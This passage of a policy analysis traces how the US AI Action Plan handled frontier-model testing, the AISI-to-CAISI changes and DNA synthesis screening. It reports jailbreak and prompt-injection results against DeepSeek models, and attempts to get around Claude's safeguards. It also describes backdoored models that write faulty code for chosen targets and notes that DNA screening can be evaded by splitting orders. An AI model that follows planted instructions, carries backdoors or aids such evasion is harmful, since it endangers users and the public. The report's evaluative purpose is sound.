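Miles Brundage, who had worked on policy at OpenAI, offered the incoming administration an early example of this argument. In *AI Policy Considerations for the Trump Administration*, he and his colleagues wrote that the government should monitor AI closely so that powerful systems would be "robust and safe tools that secure American dominance". They suggested that DARPA host safety research because it overlaps with defense against chemical and biological weapons. They still mentioned extinction, and tied it to Trump's description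 of AI's risks as "scary". The acknowledgments thank Dean Ball, among others, so at least one version of this argument had reached the plan's future author before he took the job.

New America, a think tank with a broader interest in fairness and rights, repeated older concerns about AI but now justified them by the need to compete. Its comment presented rigorous evaluation for "accuracy, fairness, bias, and safety" as a condition for building AI that can "outperform competitors".

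OpenAI's position had changed the most from its earlier public statements. In May 2023, Sam Altman told a Senate subcommittee that a new federal agency should license AI models above a certain level of capability and be able to revoke those licenses. By March 2025, the company wanted a voluntary arrangement and protection from state law, and it gave different reasons.

In July 2023 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned the same subcommittee that AI might soon help people make biological weapons. He wanted a secure supply chain for chips, tests that new models would have to pass before release, and money for NIST's work on measurement. In 2025 Anthropic still cited biological and cyber weapons, and still wanted chip controls, government testing and a role for NIST. But it now wanted tests to be required only "if there is evidence" of critical risks to national security.

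CAIP kept more of its earlier position. Its 2024 model bill would have created a federal agency to issue permits for the most powerful AI systems. In its 2025 comment, CAIP still asked for mandatory oversight, this time through outside audits, citing the danger that AI could help terrorists.

At least one company, Anthropic, was therefore already making the security argument under Biden. The larger change in 2025 was that some companies stopped asking for binding rules or asked for weaker ones. CAIP's experience also suggests that using the right language had limited effect. It argued for mandatory audits on grounds that the administration accepted for other measures, but the plan does not include them.

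The change of language also makes safety advocates harder to count. Carvão and colleagues had Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash assign each comment up to two of six worldviews, including "Safety Advocate" and "National Security Hawk". In a trial, it agreed with an OpenAI model on worldviews about 85% of the time. The researchers told Gemini to choose the hawk label when a comment stressed American leadership in international competition. An advocate who wrote about terrorists and China to please the White House could easily be labeled a hawk, with safety as a second label or not at all. The researchers themselves classified Anthropic as both a hawk and a safety advocate.

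### The administration's view

OSTP's request already favored one kind of answer, because it asked for priority actions that would strengthen American dominance and keep "unnecessarily burdensome requirements" from hampering companies. Five days after the comment period opened, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety", which gave anyone still drafting a comment good reason to avoid the word "safety".

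Some officials distrusted the security argument too. When Howard Lutnick renamed the AI Safety Institute in June 2025, he complained that "censorship and regulations" had long operated "under the guise of national security". In October, after the plan's release, David Sacks accused Anthropic of using "fear-mongering" to pursue "regulatory capture", by which he meant encouraging rules that would burden smaller rivals more than Anthropic itself.

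The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz argued in its comment that rules written for harms nobody has yet seen may miss the real ones, and that large companies can usually afford compliance better than small ones. It objected to "onerous regulatory hoops based on speculative fear" and wanted the government to instead punish people who misuse AI.

Support from a large company could also count against a proposal. In Frazier, Rozenshtein and Ball's *Navigating AI Policy* (2025), a podcast recorded on Ball's last day in the White House, Ball said that many Republicans were wary of the technology companies. He gave Google's earlier refusal to work with the Pentagon as one reason, and said others feared what the companies were doing to children or the economy. Some people on the right instead wanted fewer rules for AI companies. Neither group was naturally receptive to safety advocates, but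 those who distrusted the companies had reasons to want the government to know more about what they were building.

### Who claimed credit

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group that supports AI safeguards, responded as soon as the plan came out. MacKenzie, in *White House Releases AI Action Plan*, wrote that the plan included several proposals ARI had shared with the administration. There were seven:

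- stronger export controls
- investment in biosecurity
- protection from synthetic media, such as deepfakes
- help for workers to adapt
- federal capacity to respond to AI incidents
- research on interpretability and control
- tests of models for national security risks

ARI says that the proposals were in the plan, not that ARI put them there. A reader could easily take this as a list of victories, but it is weak evidence of ARI's influence. Trump had already signed a law against some intimate deepfakes in May, and executive orders on AI education and skilled trades before that. Several companies and think tanks had proposed the tests, and three think tanks had proposed an incident database. Ball had supported model testing and interpretability research in print before anyone could file a comment.

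MacKenzie also acknowledged a defeat. ARI had opposed any moratorium on state AI laws that lacked adequate federal safeguards, but the plan directed agencies to consider state rules when awarding money. ARI's president, Brad Carson, described the plan as more oversight of AI systems with "a hands-off approach to hard and fast regulations".

Other groups differed over whose requests shaped the plan. Public Knowledge's *President Trump's AI Action Plan Misses the Mark* criticized the plan but said that some experts' messages from the public comments had clearly "reached the White House", and listed evaluations, interpretability and control. Kate Brennan of the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, said that "Big Tech got exactly what it wanted". She was talking mainly about data centers and deregulation, so both judgments can be partly right. Neither group offered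 evidence beyond the resemblance between the plan and earlier requests.

### What the comments could have changed

Ball called the comments "essential", but the ones he singled out when speaking to Statecraft were about data center power. He also enjoyed reading what dairy farmers' groups thought about AI, but the plan has no section on agriculture because he found too few proposals he was sure about.

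Ball told Frazier and colleagues that OSTP had turned down "a lot of great ideas" from the comments to keep the plan short and focused. So at least some people in the White House read the submissions and chose among them. Nobody has published a list of the ideas they used, and Ball's only example of a useful comment is unrelated to safety.

The example suggests that comments were most likely to matter on subjects Ball was still learning about, such as electricity. He had written about frontier testing and interpretability before he arrived, so comments supporting them could at most reassure him or help him persuade an agency. Safety groups probably had little effect on those provisions through the comment process, though they may have shaped his views in earlier years.

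The comments are a more plausible source for the subjects missing from Ball's known earlier proposals. Those subjects include incident response, a center for sharing threat information and chips that can verify their location, all of which appeared in the comments. The commenters who influenced the plan need not have been safety advocates, however. One request for an AI information-sharing center came from True Ventures, a venture capital firm that used the same comment to oppose making AI developers liable for downstream harms.

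## Government testing of frontier models

Two sections of the Action Plan concern government tests of AI. The section in the third pillar covers what a powerful model could help somebody do, such as break into computer networks or make chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. The section in the first pillar, "Build an AI Evaluations Ecosystem", covers the methods and facilities needed to measure how well any AI system works. Both give CAISI a large role. The White House did not need the public comments to suggest either subject, because CAISI's predecessor, AISI, was testing frontier models before Trump took office. The question is why an administration that was cancelling Biden's AI policies kept this one.

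### What each section calls for

The section on frontier models has four actions. In the first two, CAISI leads tests of American and adversaries' models with help from other agencies. In the third, the Pentagon, the Energy Department, the intelligence agencies and NIST are to prioritize recruiting leading AI researchers. In the fourth, CAISI, security agencies and research institutions are to build national security evaluations and keep them current. The plan repeats this last action under biosecurity.

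The evaluations section, which AGORA reproduces in full, has five:

- NIST, including CAISI, publishes guidelines that help federal agencies test AI for their own work and for compliance with existing law.
- NIST, the Energy Department and the National Science Foundation (NSF) support the science of measuring AI.
- CAISI hosts meetings at least twice a year where agencies and researchers compare methods.
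- The Energy Department and NSF invest in testbeds, secure settings where researchers can try out AI systems for farming, transport or health care.
- The Commerce Department convenes the NIST AI Consortium, a group of outside organizations, to develop shared measurement techniques.

The plan assigns all of these tasks to federal agencies, and companies' participation is voluntary. It comes closest to giving test results legal weight in the paragraph above the list, where it suggests that over time regulators "should explore the use of evaluations" when they apply existing law to AI. For example, a medical regulator could rely on a standard test when deciding whether an AI product meets current rules.

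### What existed before Trump

NIST, a measurement laboratory, has compared search systems since the 1990s and face recognition programs since 2000. In the face recognition tests, developers voluntarily submit their programs, and NIST runs them all on the same images and publishes the error rates. Nobody needs NIST's approval to sell a system, but buyers can read the results. The plan's evaluations section applies much the same approach to AI in general.

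Biden's order of October 2023 extended this work to dangerous abilities. Its first principle is that safe AI requires "robust, reliable, repeatable, and standardized evaluations". The order directed NIST to create benchmarks for abilities that could cause harm, such as in cybersecurity and biosecurity, and to work with the Energy Department and NSF on testbeds. The administration announced AISI two days later and added a consortium of more than 200 companies, universities and other organizations in February 2024. The Action Plan also assigns the testbeds to the Energy Department and NSF, and it reconvenes the consortium without "safety" in its name. This strongly suggests that most of the evaluations section continues work from the Biden years.

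In August 2024, AISI signed voluntary agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after public release, so that its staff could test them and suggest fixes. AISI had no power to delay a release. Late that year, it and the British government's AI Safety Institute jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and then OpenAI's o1. The testers had the models answer questions about laboratory biology, attempt hacking exercises and carry out programming tasks, and compared the scores with those of other models. With Claude, they also tried to get around the safeguards that make it refuse dangerous requests.

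On 24 October 2024 Biden signed a national security memorandum on AI, which divided the testing among agencies. AISI became the government's main point of contact for private developers and was to test at least two frontier models within 180 days, before their release. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks, was to build classified tests of models' hacking ability. The Energy Department, which maintains the nuclear arsenal, was to build them for nuclear and radiological risks. A month later AISI formed a task force with the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments and the National Institutes of Health.

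By January 2025, the government already had most of what the plan's section on frontier models later called for, including voluntary access, a lead office at NIST and help from the weapons agencies. The memorandum also directed AISI to test whether models could act maliciously on their own or automate the development of other dangerous models. The plan's section leaves out this risk, which many safety advocates worry about most.

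AISI's weakness was that no law had established it. In October 2024, more than 60 companies and nonprofits, including OpenAI and Anthropic, asked Congress in a letter to make the institute permanent. The organizers were the Information Technology Industry Council, a technology trade association, and Americans for Responsible Innovation, the advocacy group that later listed which of its proposals were in the plan. Congress did not act before Trump took office.

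### How AISI became CAISI

Elizabeth Kelly, AISI's first director, left in February 2025. News reports that month said NIST was preparing to dismiss about 500 recently hired employees, including nearly everyone at AISI. The institute was also absent from the Paris summit where Vance gave his speech. Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) reports that the institute had been "bracing for changes" since the inauguration. In their March 2025 comments, Anthropic asked the White House to keep the institute and give it legal authority, while OpenAI suggested reimagining it.

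The decision was up to Howard Lutnick, whose department includes NIST. At an awards ceremony on 27 May, he described a voluntary service for companies and promised not to regulate. He said "you want a place to go" to learn whether somebody had checked a model and whether it was safe. ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation* takes these remarks from the entertainment news site Deadline. Two days later, Axios reported that the institute would be renamed the Center for AI Safety and Leadership, and that its responsibilities were largely unchanged in a draft press release.

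The name Lutnick announced on 3 June no longer included "safety". Nobody has publicly explained why. The Axios report relied on two unnamed sources, so the earlier name may only have been a proposal. The Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) says that Lutnick acted under Trump's direction, and it justifies the change to the institute as freedom from regulation. Lutnick complained of censorship and promised that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards". AISI had never been able to limit anyone, because companies took part by choice. The argument therefore fits Biden's order better than it fits the institute.

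The statement then lists tasks that closely resemble the old ones. CAISI would make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of abilities that threaten national security. It would focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. That phrase probably excludes the more speculative danger of models acting on their own. One new task is to represent the United States abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology, which AISI would have been very unlikely to do under Biden.

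Parts of the list reappear almost word for word in the Action Plan seven weeks later. Both documents have CAISI assess American and adversary systems, the adoption of foreign AI and "the state of international AI competition". Both also have it look for "malign foreign influence" and "the possibility of backdoors" in adversaries' models. Phrases this unusual almost certainly have a common source. In early June the plan was in clearance and Commerce was reviewing nearly all of it, so the text could have passed from the department to Ball's draft or the other way. Either way, officials were sharing this language inside the government. An outside comment might have supplied it first, but there is no known evidence of that.

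### Who wanted the tests

Companies had practical reasons to keep the institute. A developer cannot easily find out alone whether its model gives useful help with a nerve agent, because much of the relevant knowledge is secret and testing it may be illegal. A single office that can call on the weapons agencies solves this problem and spares the company from dealing with several departments. OpenAI asked in its comment for a "front door" to the government, and Lutnick's statement made CAISI "industry's primary point of contact". The 2024 memorandum had already given AISI that role in nearly the same words, so company support better explains why Lutnick kept the role than where he got it.

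The security agencies also had an interest, since they had joined AISI's task force and the plan has them work with CAISI, but there is no public record that they lobbied to save the office. When the government built a larger testing program in 2026, it put the NSA in charge, which suggests that security officials valued the tests more than they valued CAISI.

Ball's support is the best documented. He had called in print for government tests of frontier models, defended AISI when its staff faced dismissal, and then drafted the plan. That is enough to explain why the plan has a section on frontier models and gives CAISI so much to do. It doesn't explain why the institute still existed, because Ball joined the White House in mid-April, after the weeks when it was most at risk, and the decision on its future was Lutnick's.

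Safety advocates also defended AISI, but nobody has shown that their comments or letters changed an official's mind in 2025. Testing had little opposition by then. After the plan came out, the Institute for Law & AI, a legal think tank concerned with AI risk, said that giving the government the staff and powers to guard against such weapons risks should be a bipartisan priority. The free-market R Street Institute praised the same section in *Cyber and National Security Implications of America's AI Action Plan*.

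Advocates had much more influence in earlier years. In early 2023 the Alignment Research Center, a safety nonprofit founded by Paul Christiano, tested OpenAI's GPT-4 for dangerous abilities before its release, one of the first such tests by an outside group. Christiano, who had led work on aligning language models at OpenAI, later became AISI's head of AI safety and still held that post in mid-2026, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. Lutnick therefore inherited an office that safety researchers had helped to design and staff, even though the statement renaming it did not use their vocabulary.

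If safety groups had stayed silent in 2025, the plan would almost certainly (perhaps around 95%) still have called for tests of frontier models. It is harder to say what would have happened if they had never worked on the subject. The NSA and the Energy Department would probably have tested models for hacking and nuclear risks anyway, because those are their missions. The chance that a civilian office would test for biological risks and publish some of its findings is much lower, perhaps about 50%.

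### Checking Chinese models

The plan gives CAISI two tasks that were not in AISI's agreements with American companies. The first is to study whether Chinese models repeat the Chinese Communist Party's positions or censor what it censors, and to publish the results "as appropriate". This task appears in the free speech section, beside the order to remove references to diversity and misinformation from NIST's risk framework, and it reflects the administration's own concerns more than those of safety groups. The second is to search for backdoors, hidden behaviors that a model shows only when something triggers them. For example, a model could write secure code for most users and faulty code for a particular target.

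At the end of September 2025, CAISI published its first large comparison, which tested three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek against four American ones. With a common jailbreak, a way of wording requests to get around safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Software agents built on the DeepSeek model were also 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions planted in the material they were working on. On the political questions, the Chinese models repeated four times as many misleading party narratives. The Commerce Department had an obvious interest in a result that favored American products, and the jailbreak figure is less informative about models that anyone can download, since their users can remove the safeguards anyway. But the tests gave American buyers information they could not easily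 have produced themselves.

The Wilson Center lists later reports on DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, another Chinese model. It also lists a preliminary assessment, made with Britain's institute (now the AI Security Institute), of how well Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 can carry out cyberattacks. The center takes the number of reports as a sign that the government now has a working evaluation program, but it found no public record of agencies using the findings when they buy software or protect infrastructure.

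The assessment of Kimi K3, published in July 2026, found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from "attempting cyber exploit development or offensive cyber operations". Ro Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party, quoted this finding in a letter to Lutnick. Citing press accounts, he complained that CAISI had stopped publishing results on propaganda and censorship in its latest evaluations, and he reminded Lutnick that the Action Plan had explicitly directed CAISI to do that research. The department could easily answer that the plan's wording, "as appropriate", lets officials choose what to publish.

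Republicans valued the reports on Chinese models too. In June 2026, after the administration restricted CAISI's publications, Senator Ted Budd of North Carolina praised the center for publicly comparing Chinese and American models. *CAISI Letter* (2026), from Budd's office, also calls CAISI's staff a trusted resource for American AI companies. Work on foreign models has given CAISI more bipartisan support than AISI ever had.

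### Agreements, staff and money

Tests of American models also continued after the renaming. On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, adding to a program that had begun with OpenAI and Anthropic. The center's director, Chris Fall, said the agreements would help it expand its work "at a critical moment", according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Later that month the Commerce Department removed the announcement from its website without explanation. The Next Web's *The US Commerce Department deletes website details* notes that the deletion did not necessarily mean the program had ended. In the summer, Transformer's sources said CAISI was still testing frontier models as it always had.

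CAISI's testing has been steadier than its leadership, which changed repeatedly in 2026. In April the White House removed Collin Burns, a respected researcher from Anthropic, four days into the job. Transformer attributes the removal partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic. Fall replaced Burns and resigned in July after three months. According to Axios' *Trump AI security agency head resigns* (2026), a Commerce official said that Fall's appointment was always meant to be temporary and that a new director would follow within weeks. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head in the meantime.

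Transformer puts CAISI's funding for 2026 at about $15 million, made up of $10 million from Congress and half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a federal technology fund. Britain's institute has almost six times as much money and more than three times the staff. The difference shows in the documents published with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable, which list several vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by CAISI. Companies may not publicize everything CAISI tells them, so the comparison probably understates its work. Transformer's main funder, Coefficient Giving, is also a large funder of AI safety work and has reason to want a stronger CAISI, but the budget figures don't depend on that.

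A House bill, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would write CAISI into law and raise its funding to $20 million, the most that budget rules allowed. Another draft would authorize $100 million and have CAISI license private organizations to audit models. The plan called for recruiting leading researchers but provided no money to do so. Transformer suggests that establishing the center in law would itself help it attract talent.

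The plan's evaluations section has produced more ordinary results. NSF has funded testbeds in agriculture, transportation, disaster response and wireless systems, according to the Wilson Center. In July 2026 NIST launched an AI Technology Evaluation platform, which grades models on data that outsiders do not have (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). Keeping the data private stops developers from training a model on the test, and NIST has long run its face recognition comparisons this way. Advocates, companies and the administration disagree least about this part of the plan, and the work would most likely have gone ahead without the plan.

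### Executive Order 14409

In spring 2026 Anthropic held back the full release of its model Mythos because it could find and exploit software weaknesses. The administration responded with Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026. He had been due to sign an earlier version on 21 May but postponed it, saying he disliked "certain aspects", reportedly after calls from David Sacks and technology executives (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). The signed order allows the government 30 days with a model, while the draft would have allowed up to 90, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*.

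The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave the Treasury, the NSA and the government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, 60 days to develop a classified benchmark of models' cyber abilities and set a threshold on it. A model that crosses the threshold is a "covered frontier model", and the director of the NSA decides which models qualify. A developer may ask the government whether a model still under development is likely to be covered. If it is, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government choose those partners together. The order names operators of critical infrastructure as an example of the organizations that early access should help.

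The 30-day period comes before the model reaches the trusted partners, not before public release as many accounts say, so the public might get the model considerably later. The order also forbids reading it as authority for mandatory licensing or preclearance. A company that declines to take part breaks no rule, although it might worry about its government contracts.

The order differs from both earlier arrangements:

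| | Biden's memorandum and the company agreements, 2024 | Action Plan, 2025 | Executive Order 14409, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead office | AISI, with the NSA and Energy Department on classified tests | CAISI, with agencies expert in weapons and cyber risks | Treasury, NSA and CISA; the NSA's director decides which models count |
| Risks | Cyberattacks, weapons, models acting on their own | Cyberattacks, weapons, new security vulnerabilities | Cyberattacks |
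| Companies' part | Voluntary | Voluntary | Voluntary, with access for up to 30 days |
| Publication | AISI published summaries of some tests | "As appropriate" for censorship in Chinese models, unspecified for American ones | Classified benchmark, results shared with developers "as appropriate" |

The order does not name CAISI, but it lists the Commerce Department, through NIST's director, among those the lead agencies must consult. Insurance Journal's *Trump Takes Hands-Off Approach to AI Cybersecurity in New Order* (2026) noted the contrast with the voluntary program that Commerce was already running. The order departs here from the plan, which had put CAISI in charge of testing for cyber risks. The order does not cover biological and chemical risks, and CAISI's own agreements remain the main route for testing for them.

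A week after the signing, officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while agencies put the order into effect. The reason given was fear that advanced models could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarizes the original Wall Street Journal report, which relied on unnamed sources. The joint assessment of Kimi K3 still came out in July, so the pause was not total.

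The White House finished the testing framework at the start of August, about when the order's 60 days ended. An official told Rozen (2026), in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*, that the administration would discuss the framework with the companies, but the official would not describe the measures it would use or how it would report results. Days earlier, Anthropic and OpenAI had disclosed that their AI tools had broken into other companies' systems. The framework was still secret in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

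### Ball's criticism

Ball criticized the order when Trump signed it and expanded on his criticism in the June interview with The Cognitive Revolution. He supported its measures for repairing software and respected the NSA's technical skill, but he objected to the secrecy. He argued that if intelligence agencies test models the public has not heard of, against standards nobody may disclose, a small group of officials decides what everyone else can use. Ball estimated that the administration's AI policy was coming from "20 people, 15 of whom don't have a ton of context for AI".

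Ball's first concern is civil liberties, since a government that controls access to the best AI could abuse it, whoever is president. He also thinks that a closed process leads to worse decisions, because a society learns to handle a new technology through many people working on it at once. Publishing more, in his view, would not reduce security overall. This is his weakest claim, because a detailed public account of how a model breaks into hospital systems could help attackers before the hospitals have fixed anything, and Ball doesn't say how much officials should hold back. He had also just agreed to join OpenAI, which benefits if the government cannot delay its models, but he had favored public testing by AISI long before he had that interest.

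The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) raises a related problem. The NSA's director both sets the threshold and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. The federation proposes that federally funded research centers with security clearances, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, check the director's work, which would let the benchmark stay secret. It also proposes that NIST publish the criteria for becoming a trusted partner.

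Ball was more hopeful about the longer run, because he saw senior officials reinventing the plan's ideas "from first principles", including technical expertise inside government and third-party evaluations. He said career staff and junior appointees read the plan and were carrying it out well, while cabinet secretaries reacted to events like Mythos without consulting it. If he is right, the plan's text had little direct effect on the most important testing decision of 2026. Ball also gave the plan too much credit, because its section on evaluations does not mention independent evaluators.

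### From CAISI to CAISSI

The dispute over Mythos and Fable showed how little authority CAISI had. In June 2026 the Commerce Department imposed temporary export controls that cut off foreign users. The administration gave companies 90 minutes' notice, according to Ball, who thought the move went against the plan's aim of exporting American AI. CAISI seems to have tested one of the models days earlier, and Fall reportedly received a briefing on the model's abilities. Transformer concluded that these evaluations had little influence on the decision, which resulted from a contest among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. Nobody in government or at the companies is legally required to act on CAISI's findings.

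Since then the center has moved closer to the White House and become less public. On 12 October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cited a report in The Information that three of the center's senior officials would report to Michael Kratsios and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross. Six months earlier, around the time Burns lost the job, Lutnick had reportedly invited the two to help manage the center. A White House official attributed the move to poor coordination with Commerce. Reuters added that Trump had just put Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, in charge of coordinating AI policy across the government.

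By then the center had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), its third name in 16 months. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* repeats the June 2025 mission statement but replaces "commercial AI systems" with "commercial SI systems". In November the Associated Press reported that staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about their independence (PBS News, *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety*, 2026). ABC News' version, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), adds that the center still had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research.

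## Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Testing can show that a model gives useful help with a pathogen, but anyone acting on that help would still need physical DNA. Laboratories usually buy DNA from commercial suppliers, and the Action Plan's biosecurity section aims to make those suppliers check what they sell and to whom. Companies and officials have worked on such checks for about 20 years.

### How screening works

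A supplier that screens its orders compares the sequence a customer wants with those of dangerous organisms and toxins, which officials call sequences of concern. It also checks that the customer is genuine and has a legitimate reason to want the material. A match does not have to end the sale, since vaccine developers need such sequences too, but it should make the supplier check the buyer more carefully.

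According to a compliance guide from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025), the federal rules of 2024 had suppliers check each stretch of 200 nucleotides, the "letters" that make up DNA, using software of their choice. Checking shorter stretches catches smaller fragments but produces more false alarms, because a short piece of a dangerous virus may also occur in harmless organisms. A buyer can also evade the checks by splitting an order among several companies and joining the pieces in the lab, so that no supplier sees the whole sequence. Customers with a benchtop synthesizer can make DNA in their own laboratories, where sequences go unchecked unless the machine screens them.

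Screening costs money, which gives an advantage to companies that skip it. Congress could remove that advantage by requiring every seller to screen. Without a new law, the executive branch can still require researchers who take federal grants to buy only from suppliers that screen. Federally funded laboratories are important customers, so suppliers have reason to screen. But a grant condition doesn't cover purchases made with private money.

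### What the plan recommends

The biosecurity section lists three actions. The first would require all institutions that receive federal money for scientific research to use suppliers and synthesis machines with sequence screening and customer checks. It would also "create enforcement mechanisms" in place of voluntary attestation, a supplier's own statement that it follows the rules. Under the second, OSTP would bring government and industry together to work out how suppliers could share data to spot "potentially fraudulent or malicious customers".

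The third action repeats word for word the one on national security evaluations in the section on frontier models, and it does not mention biology. Ball cleared each section separately with the agencies it concerned, so few officials would have seen both lists, which may be why nobody removed the duplicate. Or he may have repeated it deliberately for readers who would only open the biosecurity section. It adds no new task, so only the funding rule and the data sharing remain to be explained.

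### From voluntary guidance to a condition of funding

Private companies and researchers took the first steps toward screening DNA orders. In 2002 scientists made poliovirus from chemicals, which showed that someone could build a virus without a natural sample. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces American screening from that point and describes it as a series of reactions to events, first by private groups and then by the government. By the mid-2000s gene synthesis companies could choose to use screening software.

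In 2006 journalists at The Guardian ordered a piece of smallpox DNA, too small to produce a virus, and had it delivered to a home address. The Institute for Progress' *Preventing the Misuse of DNA Synthesis* suggests that the controversy may have pushed governments and industry to act, though researchers were already discussing the problem. In 2007 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a group of outside government advisers, recommended building screening tools that both suppliers and buyers could use. The leading suppliers formed a trade association, the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members agreed to screen orders.

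The federal government began with voluntary guidance from the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which published a draft for comment, *Screening Framework Guidance for Synthetic Double-Stranded DNA Providers* (2009), and the final version in 2010. The Biden administration's 2022 biodefense strategy called for stronger screening, according to *Securing Commercial Nucleic Acid Synthesis*, an article on the website of the DNA manufacturer Twist Bioscience. HHS's revised guidance (2023) covered more of the market, including customers, resellers and makers of benchtop synthesis machines. But its baseline standards were still only recommendations, and companies could ignore them without penalty.

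Biden's Executive Order 14110 made screening part of AI policy in October 2023. It told agencies that fund life sciences research to make screening a condition of their grants. OSTP published the rules on 29 April 2024 in its Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening, which ASPR, the HHS office for emergency preparedness, summarizes in *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. Researchers with federal life sciences funding were to buy synthetic DNA and synthesis machines only from companies that followed the Framework.

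The Framework relied on suppliers' own statements that they complied, which they could make on a CDC form or in some other way. Nobody in government had to check whether the screening worked.

Several agencies wrote the condition into their grant terms, with a deadline of 26 April 2025. But on 20 January Trump revoked the order on which the Framework was based, without saying whether the Framework still applied. So when OSTP asked for comments on the plan, the rule was due to take effect soon, but it was unclear whether it was still valid.

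### The order on biological research

Trump settled part of this on 5 May 2025, eleven weeks before the plan came out, when he signed Executive Order 14292, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*. The order is mainly about gain-of-function research, experiments that can make a pathogen more harmful or more contagious, and it does not mention AI. It blames the Biden administration for allowing such work with too little oversight and for funding research in China, and it refers to COVID-19.

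One paragraph on synthetic DNA gave OSTP's director 90 days, until 3 August, to revise or replace the 2024 Framework so that screening would be "comprehensive, scalable, and verifiable". Agencies that fund life sciences research were to make sure purchases went through suppliers that followed the new version. Another section gave OSTP 180 days to plan for screening outside federally funded research and to draft a legislative proposal for any powers the government lacked.

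The new Framework also had to include the order's enforcement terms. Grant recipients must agree that compliance affects the government's decision to pay, which exposes violators to liability under the False Claims Act, the law against defrauding the government. A violation by one researcher may count against the whole institution. Violators may lose their current funding immediately and become ineligible for new life sciences grants for up to five years.

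These terms came from the dispute over gain-of-function research. According to the White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Achieves Improved Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), the administration wanted enforcement because researchers had used "subjective interpretation" of earlier policies to escape oversight. The order then applied the same penalties to DNA purchases. The plan's call for enforcement "rather than relying on voluntary attestation" therefore follows a decision the president had already made for reasons unrelated to AI.

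Gerald Parker, who led the White House Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy, seems to have been the order's main author. (Lynne Parker, who ran OSTP during the consultation, is a different person.) *Trump's Broad Ban On Risky Gain-Of-Function Research Nears Completion*, published by the Daily Caller News Foundation in April 2025, cites an anonymous source who had worked with the National Security Council. The source said Parker was steering the order and had shut out agencies that had long defended gain-of-function research, above all the infectious disease institute at the National Institutes of Health. After the signing, the outlet again named Parker as the person drafting and refining the order.

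Parker also had the background to write the DNA paragraph. He had commanded the Army's infectious disease research institute and led the same advisory board that recommended screening tools in 2007, though no public account identifies who wrote the paragraph. The order's timing also fits the gain-of-function dispute better than the DNA rule. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* notes that Biden's oversight policy for risky pathogen research was due to take effect on 6 May, a day after Trump signed the order. The Framework's deadline had passed nine days before he signed.

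It is less clear how the provision got into the plan. Ball's known earlier proposals did not include DNA screening. He had most of a draft by late April, so he may have included it before Trump signed the order, or he may have added it in May or June, when his office had the job of rewriting the Framework. Either way, the plan could hardly have left out a rule that the president had just told OSTP to strengthen.

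### What biosecurity groups asked for

Two biosecurity organizations sent OSTP comments that discuss screening in detail. The Johns Hopkins center, a university research group on epidemics and biological weapons, sent *Response to AI Action Plan Request for Comment* (Hopkins, Cicero and Inglesby, 2025). NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, published its comment as *Response to RFI* (Carter and Teran). Both groups treat DNA synthesis as the point where a digital design becomes a physical danger. Hopkins, Cicero and Inglesby call screening one of the last lines of defense, because a person who had misused a model would still need materials.

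Melissa Hopkins and colleagues mostly wanted to save the existing rule. Their center runs a website that helps companies and researchers comply with the Framework, and people were asking the center whether the Framework still applied. Hopkins and her colleagues expected that fewer suppliers were attesting because of this uncertainty. They asked the administration to "preserve and reaffirm" the Framework, extend its deadline by a couple of months, and find out what guidance people needed.

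Carter and Teran asked OSTP to "bolster" the Framework and update it every two years. They made the common mistake of attributing the revocation of Biden's order to Trump's order 14179. This table compares both comments with the earlier rules and the plan.

| In the plan | 2024 Framework | May 2025 order | Johns Hopkins comment | NTI comment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grant recipients buy only from suppliers that screen | Yes, for life sciences funding | Yes, for life sciences funding | Keep the existing rule | Strengthen the existing rule |
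| The rule covers synthesis machines | Yes | Yes | Supports stricter rules due in 2026 | Not mentioned |
| Suppliers check customers | Yes | Not spelled out | Keep the existing rule | Not spelled out |
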